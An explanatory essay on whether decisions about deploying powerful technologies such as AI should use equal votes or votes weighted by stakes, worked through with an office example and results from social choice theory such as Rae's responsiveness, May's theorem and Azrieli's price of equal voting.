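# Equal votes or votes weighted by stakes: who should decide on powerful technologies

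## Votes, stakes and what people can foresee

A voting rule turns the separate preferences of a group's members into one decision. Under the most familiar rule, every member has one vote and the option with more votes wins. Under another, members who have more to gain or lose from the decision get more votes. The choice between these rules matters most when a decision has large effects that fall unevenly, as decisions about whether to release or use a powerful technology often do.

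Suppose five people, A, B, C, D and E, share an office and must decide whether to deploy an AI system there. The system would take over or transform most of A's daily work, while the other four would notice it for an hour or two. A has three times as much to gain or lose as each of the others, so their stakes are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. A and B oppose the system, while C, D and E favour it. With one vote each, they deploy it by three votes to two. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, the opponents have 3 + 1 = 4 and the supporters have 3, so they don't deploy it.

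The two ways of counting agree more often than this example suggests. If A stands alone, the other four win either way, by four votes to one or by a weight of 4 to 3. If A has two or more allies, A's side wins either way. The result depends on the rule only when A has exactly one ally, which happens in 8 of the 32 ways five people can each vote for or against. A is a high-stake minority of one. A high-stake minority is any group that is too small to win an equal vote but whose members have much more to gain or lose than the rest. Weighted votes help such a group, though in the office example they don't give A a veto.

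### Stakes, weights and power

A person's stake is how much better or worse off they would be under one option than under the other. It has a size and a direction. A's stake has size 3, and it points against deployment if A would be worse off with the system. To simplify the arithmetic, we measure stakes from the midpoint between the two outcomes, so a voter whose stake has size s gains s if the decision suits them and loses s if it does not. The full difference between the outcomes is 2s, but this doubling doesn't affect comparisons between voters because it applies to everyone.

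In *Democracy and Proportionality*, a 2010 article defending power in proportion to stakes, Brighouse and Fleurbaey define a person's stake by how much a decision affects their interests, which they understand as human flourishing and not money alone. Strong feeling does not enlarge a stake, so B's stake is still 1 even if B is indignant. One objection is that a group able to measure everyone's stake would seem to know already which option is best and could skip the vote. They reply that people often know roughly how large someone's stake is without knowing whether the decision would help or harm that person. Everyone in the office can see that A's work would change most, but the others may learn only from A's ballot whether A dreads losing that work or longs to be rid of it.

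A person's stake also depends on which two options are being compared. A might care a great deal whether the office deploys the system now or after a year of testing, but hardly at all whether it deploys the system after a year or never. Assigning A one middling stake across all three options would be inaccurate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that a group would therefore have to measure stakes separately for every pair of options, and they concede that this could be tedious. The difficulty does not arise when the only options are deploying and not deploying.

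A voting weight is the number by which the people counting the votes multiply a ballot. Under equal voting every ballot has the same weight, and with two options and no bias towards either, this amounts to simple majority rule. Kenneth May proved a precise version of that claim in 1952. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, sets out the four conditions May used:

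- The rule must always yield a verdict, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Two voters who swap ballots must not change the result.
- If everyone reversed their vote, the result must reverse too.
- If an option is level or ahead and one more voter moves to it, that option must win outright.

Simple majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets all four of May's conditions. Saunders points out that May considered only rules that leave nothing to chance. A group could instead draw one ballot at random and follow it, and every voter would still have an equal chance of deciding the outcome. Equality among voters therefore does not by itself justify majority rule.

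Under stake-weighted voting, each ballot's weight is proportional to the voter's stake, and the option with the greater total weight wins. This rule breaks May's condition about swapping ballots, because if A and C trade ballots in the example above, the opponents' total falls from 4 to 2 and the office deploys the system.

A voter's weight is different from their voting power, which is the chance that their ballot changes the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a small case in which someone has a vote but no power. One voter has a single vote and three others have two votes each, so a proposal needs four of the seven votes to pass. If at most one of the larger voters supports it, the single vote can bring the total to no more than three. If two or more support it, it already has the four votes it needs. Saunders notes that Luxembourg was in the same position in 1958 under the weighted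 votes of the European Economic Community.

In the office, the distortion favours the larger voter. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, assumes that every combination of ballots is equally likely. On that assumption, with equal votes, each of the five is decisive when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 combinations. With weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, A is decisive in 14 of 16 and each of the others in only 2 of 16. A therefore has seven times B's power with only three times the weight.

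Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude that a group should set weights in proportion to stakes and ignore power indices. They argue that small groups cannot fine-tune power. With two voters, for example, either one has all the power or they share it equally. In large electorates, they say, the gap between weight and power is not so important. Equal weights do not guarantee equal power either. Saunders imagines nine people with one vote each, five of whom always vote together. The other four may get what they want when they agree with the five, but their votes never change the result.

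### Exposure and money invested

"Stake" can also mean a financial investment. Company shareholders commonly vote in proportion to the shares they own, and in many blockchain projects, holders of a digital token vote in proportion to their tokens. Both systems weight votes by money invested, whereas a stake as defined above is exposure to consequences.

Investment and exposure overlap, because someone who has put their savings into a company suffers when it fails, but one can be large when the other is small. A large fund with a small part of its assets in an AI developer may cast millions of votes and be barely affected by the result, while a worker who owns no shares has no vote at that meeting and may lose most of their job. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recall that older electoral systems denied the vote to people without property, partly on the view that political decisions concerned only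 taxpayers. Those systems treated property as a measure of exposure, but it was a poor one, since a law can ruin someone who owns nothing. The dispute over equal votes is about exposure, and money invested matters to it only to the extent that gaining or losing that money changes how well a person's life goes.

### Prudence and fairness

People can defend a voting rule on prudential or moral grounds. A prudential justification is that each person should accept the rule because they can expect to do better under it than under the alternatives. A moral justification is based on something else, such as fairness or equal respect, and may require people to accept a rule that leaves them worse off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proportionality principle, that power should be proportional to stakes, is a moral claim.

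Prudence is the more modest basis, since it doesn't require anyone to be generous, but it can fail to produce agreement when people already know which side they are on. Suppose the five people in the office know that A and B are against the system and C, D and E are for it. A and B would win with weighted votes, and the other three would win with equal ones. Self-interest alone will therefore not lead them to agree on a rule, though any of them might still argue that one rule is the fair one. A prudential argument can persuade all five only if they hear it before they know who will be on which side.

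### Two veils

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock base their theory on a person who chooses the rule for a whole series of collective decisions but cannot predict their own part in any one of them. This person expects to win sometimes and lose sometimes. They gain nothing by bending the rule in favour of a particular class or faction, because they may turn out to be outside it, so self-interest leads them to a rule that works well for people in general. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players who discuss the rules of a game before it starts. They remark that their argument, which rests on self-interest throughout, never required them to ask whether a rule serves "social welfare" or the "common good".

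This condition is now called the veil of uncertainty, though the chapter does not use that term. It describes uncertainty that people actually have. A commentary on Econlib, an online economics library, explains it through Buchanan's standard example, the rules of liability for accidents. People know a good deal about themselves, but not whether they will one day cause an accident or suffer one. Because almost everyone is similarly unsure, Buchanan thought near-unanimous agreement on such rules was feasible.

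John Rawls's theory of justice uses a thought experiment called the veil of ignorance. People imagine that they must agree on principles of justice without knowing any of their personal characteristics or their own conceptions of the good (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). The veil is meant to stop people from rigging the agreement in their own favour, which they cannot do if they don't know what sets them apart from others (Liberty Matters, *James Buchanan’s Constitutional Contractarianism*, 2013). The economist John Harsanyi had already developed a version with probabilities in the 1950s. He asked what people would choose if they had an equal chance of obtaining any position in society (Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark, *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, 1980).

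People behind a veil of uncertainty don't know which side of future decisions they will be on, while people behind a veil of ignorance don't know who they are, and so don't know how large their stakes are.

The veil of uncertainty is easy to confuse with the veil of ignorance. Buchanan, in *Rawls on Justice as Fairness*, recalled that he had at first thought Rawls's approach closely analogous, even if not identical, to the study of fair games on which he and Tullock had drawn. The confusion does little harm when stakes are equal, because there are no differences in stakes to hide, but it matters a great deal in the office. Behind the veil of uncertainty, A does not know whether the system will turn out to be welcome or how the others will vote, but does know that the decision weighs three times as heavily on A as on anyone else. Behind Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance, each of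 the five must assume a one-in-five chance of being A, with a stake of 3, and a four-in-five chance of having a stake of 1. People in that position have to look after everyone's interests in order to look after their own, which is why philosophers use the device to reach moral conclusions. It cannot show what is prudent for the actual A, because A knows which of the five they are.

Buchanan and Tullock argue that the more people must agree before a group can act, the less harm each person expects from decisions that go against them, but the more time and bargaining each decision takes. Behind the veil of uncertainty, a prudent person would pick the rule that minimizes the total of expected harm and decision-making effort. Buchanan and Tullock do not claim that this would be majority rule, because they find no reason why the lowest total should fall at one half. A requirement of 51 per cent,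 they say, does not seem much preferable to one of 49. Their analysis also considers only how many people must agree, not whether some votes should carry more weight. The prudential case for equal votes and a simple majority needs a further argument, which the political scientist Douglas Rae supplied in 1969 by asking which rule most often gives a person the result they want.

It is therefore an open question whether equal voting is still the prudent choice when stakes differ. Getting one's way as often as possible is a sensible aim for someone to whom every decision matters equally. It is less obviously sensible for A, who might gladly lose several votes on small matters to win this one, and who can foresee this despite the veil of uncertainty. B, C, D and E can foresee it too, and they have their own reasons to refuse A the extra weight.

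The other question is whether the argument applies to a decision to deploy an AI system. Buchanan and Tullock say that their analysis has little relevance to a society so sharply divided that people can predict lasting coalitions, one of which already has the advantage when the group chooses its rules. Saunders similarly argues that majority rule is easiest to defend when majorities keep changing. He suggests that people who know in advance that they will always lose have no more reason to accept it than to settle a dispute with a biased coin. If workers in A's position can tell years ahead which side they will be on, they don't have the uncertainty that the argument requires.

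The argument also assumes that the people who bear the consequences are the people who vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that every election so far has used unequal weights, usually giving equal weight to the members of an electorate and zero to everyone else. The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, so under that principle the zero weights need a defence. A widely used AI system affects many people who have no vote on its release.

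## Why equal votes are prudent when nobody knows which side they will be on

Suppose the five people in the office have not yet heard of the AI system. They know only that they will face a long series of decisions about how they work, each between two options, and they want to agree on a voting rule beforehand. Suppose also that each decision will matter equally to all five, and that none of them can tell which side they will be on. They then all have a self-interested reason to choose equal votes and a simple majority.

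Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, worked out why. He imagined a committee member who chooses a decision rule without knowing which side they will be on. The member wants to get their way as often as possible, so they look for the rule under which the committee least often rejects a proposal they support or adopts one they oppose.

A committee of five can choose among five rules that differ only in how many supporters a proposal needs, from one to all five. Rae assumed that each member is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, whatever the others do, so all 32 combinations of ballots are equally likely. The chances for any one member, such as A, are then as follows.

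| Votes needed to adopt | A supports it, but it fails | A opposes it, but it passes | A gets the preferred result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15/32 | 17/32 |
| 2 | 1/32 | 11/32 | 20/32 |
| 3 | 5/32 | 5/32 | 22/32 |
| 4 | 11/32 | 1/32 | 20/32 |
| 5 | 15/32 | 0 | 17/32 |

As the threshold rises, A suffers fewer unwanted changes but loses more of the changes A wants. A is disappointed least often when three votes are enough, and then gets the preferred result 22 times in 32, or 11/16. Rae left out the combination where nobody supports the proposal, since a committee would not vote on a proposal with no support. Leaving it out lowers every figure in the last column slightly, but majority rule still gives the best result.

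### Responsiveness and the proof

The last column of the table gives A's responsiveness, which is the probability that the collective decision matches a given person's preference. It also goes by the name of the Rae index. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, define it by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of ballots in which the person ends up on the winning side:

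r_i = Σ p(x), summed over every combination of ballots x in which the decision matches person i's preference

Here p(x) is the probability of the combination x. A person with a stake of size s gains s with probability r and loses s with probability 1 − r, so their expected gain from a decision is s(2r − 1). For each of the five people in the office, majority rule gives an expected gain of 3/8 of s. When every decision carries the same stake, the rule with the highest responsiveness therefore also gives the highest expected gain.

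*Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proved Rae's result for committees of any size. A shorter proof only requires counting satisfied voters. If k of the n voters favour a proposal, adopting it satisfies k people and rejecting it satisfies n − k. Majority rule always picks the option that satisfies more people. No other rule can do better for any combination of ballots, so none can satisfy more people on average, however likely each combination is.

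The group's average responsiveness is the expected number of satisfied people divided by n. If the rule treats all voters alike and nobody has reason to think their prospects differ from anyone else's, each person's responsiveness equals that average. The rule that satisfies the most people on average then also gives each person the best chance of being satisfied.

Rae compared only thresholds, but this proof also covers lotteries and, as long as stakes are equal, rules that give some members extra votes. Groups with an even number of members can tie. Berndt Rasmussen (2013) points out in *Democracy and the Common Good*, a study of weighted voting, that in such groups requiring at least half the votes does exactly as well as requiring more than half.

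The result is easy to check by hand with three voters, who can cast eight combinations of ballots. In two of them all three people agree, and majority rule satisfies all three. In the other six they split two to one, and it satisfies two. That makes 18 satisfied voters out of a possible 24, so each person has a 3/4 chance of being satisfied. If a change needs unanimous support, a single opponent can defeat the other two, which happens in three of the eight combinations. The total then falls to 15 out of 24, or 5/8.

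If one of the three decides alone, that person always gets their way and the other two do so half the time, for an average of 2/3. A person who expected to be the dictator would prefer dictatorship to majority rule, so majority rule's higher average of 3/4 only persuades people who don't know which of the three the dictator will be.

### Large groups

There is another way to calculate responsiveness. A's vote changes the result only when the other voters split evenly. Call the chance of that P. When it happens, A is certain to get the preferred result. Otherwise the others have already settled the matter, and A agrees with them half the time. So

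r = P + (1 − P)/2 = 1/2 + P/2

With five voters P is 6/16, which gives 11/16 again.

As the group grows, an even split becomes less likely. For large n, P is close to 0.8/√n, so responsiveness is about 1/2 + 0.4/√n. With 101 voters it is 54 per cent, and with a million it is 50.04 per cent. If all eight billion people voted, it would exceed one half by a little over 4 in a million. Someone who stood to gain or lose £10,000 could expect to be about 9 pence better off under majority rule than under a coin toss. Rae's argument ignores the cost of voting, which could exceed 9 pence even for someone who lives a short walk from the polling station.

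Majority rule is still the best rule in a group of this size. Following one ballot drawn at random would raise each person's responsiveness above one half by only 1/(2n), which is less than one in ten billion for eight billion people. But a self-interested person has almost nothing to gain from any of these rules, because eight billion independent coin tosses come out almost exactly level. On average, the larger side would exceed half of humanity by only about 36,000 people.

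### When opinion leans one way

Actual opinion rarely divides so evenly, because people respond to the same events and share many of the same interests. Suppose that 60 per cent of a population will favour one option and 40 per cent the other, and that nobody knows which group they will be in. Majority rule satisfies 60 per cent of people. A randomly chosen decider has a 60 per cent chance of coming from the larger group and satisfying 60 per cent of people, and a 40 per cent chance of coming from the smaller group and satisfying 40 per cent. The average share satisfied is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52 per cent.

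So majority rule raises a person's chance of getting the option they prefer by 8 percentage points, whether the population is a hundred or eight billion. If the larger side has a share m, the advantage over a random decider is (1 − m)(2m − 1). This is greatest when three quarters of the population are on one side. Majority rule then satisfies 75 per cent of people, and a random decider satisfies 62.5 per cent on average. The advantage shrinks when almost everyone agrees, because nearly any decider would choose the same option.

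The case for majority rule in a large population rests on opinion being lopsided and on people not knowing which side they will be on. If opinion splits 60 to 40, people who don't know their side have, on average, a 60 per cent chance of getting their way under majority rule. Once they know their sides, the larger group is certain to get its way and the smaller group is certain not to, though a randomly chosen decider would have given the smaller group a 40 per cent chance.

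People must also agree about the odds, or their support for a rule may rest on a mistake. Nakada and colleagues describe supporters and opponents of an amendment, where each side believes that more than two thirds of all voters agree with it. Both sides would welcome a rule requiring a two-thirds majority because each expects to win under it, but their beliefs cannot both be true.

### Preferences of different strength

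*The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) drops the assumption that every decision matters equally. In its model, each person will care a great deal about some decisions and little about others, but nobody knows beforehand which. When a decision arrives, each person learns which side they are on and how much they have at stake, but others cannot observe either.

If votes counted for more when people reported stronger preferences, anyone who favoured an option would claim whatever strength gave it the best chance, whether they cared a little or a lot. If preferences are independent between people, a rule that leaves no reason to lie must therefore give a mild supporter the same chance of success as a passionate one. Such rules can differ only in responsiveness, meaning how often people get their way. Schmitz and Tröger conclude that, among such rules that treat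 voters alike, none gives people a higher expected benefit than majority rule.

Under these conditions, the argument for equal votes holds even if the people in the office expect every decision to affect some of them more than others, as long as nobody can foresee or observe who will be more affected. They could even wait to choose majority rule until each had learned their own preference. If one of three voters already knows that they oppose a proposal, and the other two are each equally likely to vote either way, that voter still has a 3/4 chance of getting their way. Schmitz and Tröger show that everyone at that stage still does better under majority rule than under any other rule that treats voters alike and favours neither option.

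Preferences are often correlated, so one person's preference carries information about another's. This doesn't weaken the case for majority rule when stakes are equal, because the short proof considers each combination of ballots separately. Often it doesn't weaken the case when stakes differ either. Schmitz and Tröger give the example of a military threat that would make everyone more inclined to spend on defence, so that someone who strongly favours the spending has reason to expect that others favour it too. In such cases, majority rule is still the best of the rules that treat voters alike and make honest voting every voter's best choice whatever the others do.

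It can fail when strong preferences tend to appear on the losing side. Schmitz and Tröger construct a case with three people, simplified here. Each decision takes one of two forms with equal probability. In one form, each person independently has a 90 per cent chance of being mildly against the proposal, with a stake of 1, and a 10 per cent chance of being strongly for it, with a stake of 3. In the other form, each has a 90 per cent chance of being mildly for it and a 10 per cent chance of being strongly against. Beforehand, all three people face the same prospects.

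When the three split two to one, there is a 90 per cent chance that two people with stakes of 1 have outvoted one person with a stake of 3, which leaves the three worse off by 1 in total. In the remaining 10 per cent of such splits, two people with stakes of 3 have outvoted one with a stake of 1, which leaves the three better off by 5 in total. The average result is −0.9 + 0.5, a loss of 0.4, whereas tossing a coin would average zero. All three would therefore do better, in expectation, by agreeing to follow unanimous votes and toss a coin whenever they disagree.

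A rule that let the single dissenter win every two-to-one split would do even better, with an average gain of 0.4. Schmitz and Tröger consider such a rule fragile, since it gives people a reason to vote honestly only if they have the right expectations about the others. In any case, equal prospects were not enough to make majority rule prudent here. None of the three could tell who would have the large stake, but all could foresee that the outvoted person would usually have the most to lose.

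### Winning on average and losing every time

The proof counts how many people each decision satisfies, regardless of who they are. Suppose a group divides 60 to 40 on each of a hundred decisions. The average person wins 60 times whether or not the sides change. If the sides keep changing, everyone wins about that often, but if they never change, 60 per cent of the people win every time and the rest never win.

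Saunders gives a smaller example in which five people always vote one way and three vote the other way on eight decisions. Under majority rule, each of the five gets their way eight times, which makes 40 satisfied preferences. If the two groups won in proportion to their numbers, each of the five would get their way five times and each of the three would get their way three times. The total would fall to 25 + 9 = 34, but nobody would lose every time. Saunders thinks this may well be the better result.

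Someone who did not yet know which group they would belong to would still have a higher average chance of winning under majority rule, at 5/8 against 17/32. But all eight decisions would depend on a single gamble, with a 3/8 chance of never winning. When sides keep changing, the same person faces many small gambles that tend to even out. Rae's argument depends only on expected frequencies, so it applies to people who do not mind this difference. A cautious person might prudently accept the lower average to avoid losing every time.

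Philosophers have doubted for similar reasons that a maximising argument can establish majority rule in general. In his survey *Majority Rule*, Novak (2014) attributes one such argument to the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who held that majority rule maximises autonomy because more people live under decisions they chose. Risse (2008), in *On the Philosophy of Group Decision Methods I*, finds "systematic deficiencies" in the standard arguments for majority rule. According to Novak, Risse objects partly that these arguments could also support other rules.

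That criticism has little force against Rae's argument when sides keep changing. Drawing one ballot at random also treats the five in the office as equals, but it gives each a responsiveness of only 3/5, compared with 11/16 under majority rule. Saunders himself recommends drawing a ballot only where a lasting minority would otherwise have no influence. The criticism does succeed in that case, because how wins are shared can reasonably matter more than how many there are.

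Even people with independent preferences have an incentive to form factions. Rae observed that three members of a committee of five could settle their position by majority among themselves, then vote as a bloc. Each would raise their responsiveness from 11/16 to 12/16, while the two outsiders would drop to 8/16, no better than a coin toss. Together, the outsiders would lose twice as much as the bloc gained. But Rae denied that factions can exploit others only under majority rule. If every change needed unanimous support, for example, a faction that benefited from existing arrangements could keep them in place against everyone else's wishes.

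Another limit of the prudential argument is that people who had reason to choose majority rule beforehand may do better by ignoring the result once they have lost a vote. Berndt Rasmussen argues that if all losers did so, the rule would collapse, to everyone's disadvantage, so prudent people would want some way of enforcing it from the start. Novak considers a common explanation that minorities comply without compulsion because they expect to win some later votes. This helps explain compliance over a long run of decisions but not in a single vote, such as a referendum on joining the European Union.

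### The assumptions

The argument for equal votes and a simple majority relies on these assumptions:

- The group chooses between two options, and nobody is indifferent.
- Voters know which option is better for them and vote for it.
- All members have equal stakes in every decision. Schmitz and Tröger's result allows stakes to differ if the differences are unforeseeable, private and independent between people.
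- An unwanted change is exactly as bad as an unwanted failure to change. Someone who fears change more would want a higher threshold.
- Beforehand, all members have the same chance of being on the winning side, and they agree on what that chance is. None of them can foresee belonging to a lasting minority.
- Members care about their average result and do not mind how wins and losses are distributed.
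- The rule treats voters alike, and no group of them votes as a bloc.
- Voting costs nothing, and losers comply with the result.
- Everyone whom the decision affects has a vote.

The figure of 11/16 and the formula for large groups also assume that people's preferences are independent and equally likely to go either way. The short proof for equal stakes does not require these assumptions.

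## What happens to the argument when stakes are unequal

The short proof for majority rule counts satisfied people. When stakes differ, a group may care more about the total its members gain than about how many of them gain. Suppose everyone in the office knows that A has a stake of 3 in every decision and the other four have stakes of 1, but nobody knows yet who will favour what. The proof still works if we count stakes instead of people, but it then supports weighting votes by stakes rather than counting them equally.

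### Counting stakes instead of people

Give each person i a weight w_i, which can be any number from zero upwards, and judge a voting rule by the weighted sum of everyone's responsiveness:

w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + … + w_nr_n

A rule maximizes this sum exactly when it is majority rule with the same weights. Rae and Taylor proved this for equal weights, and Marc Fleurbaey extended it to unequal weights in 2008, so Nakada and colleagues call it the Rae–Taylor–Fleurbaey theorem.

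For each combination of ballots, the people who wanted the chosen option add their total weight, multiplied by the probability of that combination, to the sum. Weighted majority rule always chooses the option with more weight behind it, so no other rule can produce a larger sum. Conversely, if every combination has some chance of occurring, a rule that ever chose the side with less weight could increase its sum by switching to the other side. In a tie, either choice adds the same amount.

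The theorem says something about welfare once the weights are stakes. Adding up each person's expected gain, s(2r − 1), over the whole group gives

expected total gain = 2(s_1r_1 + … + s_nr_n) − (s_1 + … + s_n)

The second bracket is the same under every rule, and the first is the weighted sum from the theorem. Stake-weighted voting therefore gives the group the highest expected total welfare of any voting rule. Like the short proof for equal stakes, this proof works even if people's preferences aren't independent, but it assumes that each person's stake is the same size whichever way they and the others vote.

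### The office again

Assume again that all 32 combinations of ballots are equally likely. The two rules then compare as follows.

| | Equal votes | Stake-weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| A's responsiveness | 11/16 | 15/16 |
| Each other person's responsiveness | 11/16 | 9/16 |
| A's expected gain | 1.125 | 2.625 |
| Each other person's expected gain | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Expected total gain | 2.625 | 3.125 |

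The two rules give different results only when A has exactly one ally, which happens in a quarter of decisions and sets stakes of 4 against 3. In those cases, equal votes leave the group worse off by 1, and weighted votes leave it better off by 1. This difference of 2 averages 0.5 across all decisions, which is 16 per cent of 3.125.

Weighted votes raise A's expected gain by 1.5 and lower each other person's by 0.25. The total rises, but the four who lose may not accept the weights. Nakada and colleagues show that a weighted majority rule without ties is efficient, meaning that any different rule, even one that uses chance, lowers somebody's responsiveness. Equal votes and votes weighted 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 are both efficient, so switching from either to the other makes someone worse off.

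The effect of the weights increases in steps as A's stake grows. If A's stake is below 2, weighted votes always produce the same result as equal ones, because A and one ally still weigh less than the other three. Between 2 and 4, A needs only one ally to win. Above 4, A outweighs everyone else combined and decides every vote alone.

Suppose A's stake is 10. With weighted votes, A always wins and expects to gain 10. The others get their way only when they agree with A, which is half the time, so they expect to gain nothing. With equal votes, A would expect to gain 3.75 and each of the others 0.375, for a total of 5.25, which is 47.5 per cent less than with weighted votes. B, C, D and E can still vote under the weighted rule, but their votes never change the result. The weighted rule maximises total welfare because, even when all four oppose A, they lose only 4 between them while A gains 10.

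With a stake of 3, by contrast, most of the expected gain comes from the ballots. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend voting with known stakes by arguing that people can know how large a stake is without knowing which option it favors. In the office example, a group that knew only the sizes could do no better than toss a coin, with an expected total gain of zero. Equal votes raise this to 2.625 by revealing who wants what, and taking account of the sizes as well adds only another 0.5.

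Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that once the group has fixed the weights, people have no more reason to vote dishonestly than under simple majority rule. But they would have a reason to exaggerate their stakes beforehand, so the group can't simply ask each person how large their weight should be.

### More than two options

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a version of the theorem that needs no probabilities and covers any number of options. It starts from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when the person who receives it is worse off. They write I_i(x) for how well person i's interests fare under option x, and they use a function f that rises more slowly as its argument grows. The best option is the one with the largest sum of f(I_i(x)) over everyone. When the group votes on two options x and y, person i's ballot has the weight

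|f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|

If everyone votes for whichever option is better for them, weighted majority rule ranks the options in the same order as the prioritarian sum. Option x beats y when the people who prefer x have more total weight than the people who prefer y. Each person's weight is the amount by which f changes for them, so when x wins, the gains in f from choosing x exceed the losses, and the sum is larger under x than under y.

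Suppose f is the square root and a decision would reduce one person's welfare from 100 to 81 and another's from 9 to 4. The first person would lose 19 units and the second only 5, but both square roots would fall by 1, so their ballots would have equal weight. If f instead leaves every number unchanged, the weights are ordinary stakes and the rule maximises total welfare.

This version also avoids the Condorcet paradox, a familiar problem with majority rule in which majorities prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Suppose three people, F, G and H, must choose one of three AI systems, X, Y and Z, which would benefit them as follows.

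| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| H | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 7 |

With equal votes, F and H choose X over Y, F and G choose Y over Z, and G and H choose Z over X, so the majority preferences form a cycle. With weighted votes, Z beats X by 4 to 2, X beats Y by 4 to 2, and Z beats Y by 6 to 2. This ranks the options Z, X, Y, the same order as their totals.

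Equal votes go wrong in the choice between Y and Z, where F and G, with only 1 each at stake, outvote H, who has 6. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that every such paradox involves a majority with less at stake than the minority it defeats. They admit that their theorem adds little to the well-known point that a group can avoid these paradoxes if it can compare people's gains and losses. The theorem's advantage is that it puts those comparisons into the voting rule itself.

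### The price of one person, one vote

The 16 per cent that the office loses by voting equally is an example of a quantity that Azrieli (2015), in *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"*, defines for groups of any size:

price = 1 − W_equal / W_best

W_best is the expected total welfare under the best voting rule of any kind. W_equal is the expected total welfare under the best rule that depends only on how many people support each option. One of Azrieli's examples is a university department deciding whether to hire someone. Colleagues in the candidate's own field usually have more to gain or lose than the rest of the department, so giving everyone one vote produces less expected total welfare than the best rule would.

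The model assumes preferences are independent. It measures a person's stake by what they would pay to get their preferred option, so a rich person may have a larger stake than a poor one even if the decision would change their lives equally. Brighouse and Fleurbaey instead measure stakes by human flourishing.

Azrieli proves that equal votes lose a larger share of the best rule's expected gain as stakes become more unequal, provided that everyone is equally likely to favour a given option and each person's stake is the same size in either direction. Suppose one unit of A's stake moves to B, so that the stakes in the office become 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Equal votes still give an expected total gain of 2.625, because everyone has the same responsiveness and the stakes still add up to 7. The best rule now gives 2.75, down from 3.125, because A's and B's stakes cancel out whenever the two disagree.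 The loss from equal votes therefore falls from 16 per cent to about 4.5 per cent, and it would be zero if all the stakes were equal.

Azrieli reports that making stakes more equal can increase the welfare loss from equal votes when people differ in how likely they are to favour an option. The loss never increases, however, when stakes are transferred between two people who are equally likely to favour it.

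The loss from weighting votes equally also rises with uncertainty about preferences, and it is highest when each person is equally likely to vote for or against. If everyone in the office has a 90 per cent chance of favouring deployment, the loss drops from 16 per cent to about 1 per cent. Most votes are then landslides, and a landslide usually has the same winner whether the group counts people or stakes.

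For a group of a given size, equal votes lose the largest share of the possible gain when one person has a great deal at stake and everyone else is almost indifferent. The best rule lets that person decide, so they gain their full stake. Under equal votes, their ballot matters only if the others split evenly, which has probability P, so they expect to gain P times their stake. The share lost is therefore 1 − P, which is 62.5 per cent for five people and about 99 per cent for 10,000, and approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

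Few electorates are so extreme. Kikuchi (2022), in *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations*, studies committees of representatives, but his result also gives the price for a large electorate if each voter counts as a separate group and stakes take the place of populations. With independent and evenly balanced preferences, the price of equal votes is approximately

1 − (average stake) / √(average squared stake)

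In a very large office where one person in five has a stake of 3 and the rest have stakes of 1, equal votes produce about 13 per cent less expected benefit than votes weighted by stakes. The loss rises to about 66 per cent if one person in ten has a stake of 100 and the rest have stakes of 1.

Even 66 per cent may be small in absolute terms. In a population of a million with those stakes, the expected gain per person is about 0.009 under equal votes and 0.025 under weighted votes. Both are tiny compared with a stake of 1, let alone 100, because a million independent preferences nearly cancel out.

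The percentage also depends on what counts as zero. The figures so far treat an unwanted result as a loss, so a coin toss has an expected value of zero. The published version, Azrieli (2018), *The price of 'one person, one vote'*, treats an unwanted result as zero and a wanted one as a gain. For someone with a stake of s, this reduces the gap between the two results from 2s to s, so the office loses 0.25 instead of 0.5. The expected totals are also larger, at 4.81 with equal votes and 5.06 with weighted votes, so the price is 5 per cent instead of 16. The worst case approaches 50 per cent instead of 100.

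In a note to that version, Azrieli reaches much the same conclusion as Schmitz and Tröger, that equal votes do as well as weighted ones if a group must use one rule for many decisions and nobody has systematically higher stakes than anyone else. Equal votes do worse when the group can predict which people will have higher stakes.

All these figures assume that everyone votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that abstention can have some of the same effect as weighting. They imagine a majority of 60 per cent with low stakes and a minority of 40 per cent with high stakes. If everyone in the minority votes and more than a third of the majority abstain, the minority wins even though every vote counts equally.

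### What rough knowledge of stakes can guarantee

Azrieli's measure is an average over many possible decisions, but a group may worry more about how badly a single vote could go. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, measure this by a voting rule's distortion, which is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total welfare to the winner's. In their model, each person's welfare from an option is zero or more.

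They take an example from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city proposed allowing taller buildings to provide more affordable housing. Suppose 10 per cent of residents are renters who might lose their homes. Each gets 100 units of welfare if the city accepts the proposal and none if it rejects it. The other 90 per cent are homeowners worried about their property values, who each get 1 unit if the city rejects the proposal and none if it accepts it. Among a hundred residents, acceptance is worth 1,000 units in total and rejection 90. A referendum rejects the proposal by 90 votes to 10, and the city ends up with less than a tenth of the welfare it could have had.

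The ratio has no upper limit. If each renter had a million units at stake, they would still cast the same ten ballots. Without information about stakes, every voting rule that doesn't use randomness has unlimited distortion, even with only two voters who disagree.

The example also shows why the average loss from equal votes can be misleading. If residents' preferences were independent, the renters would usually be divided and their votes would often cancel out. Here the renters all want the same thing, and equal votes impose a loss on every one of them.

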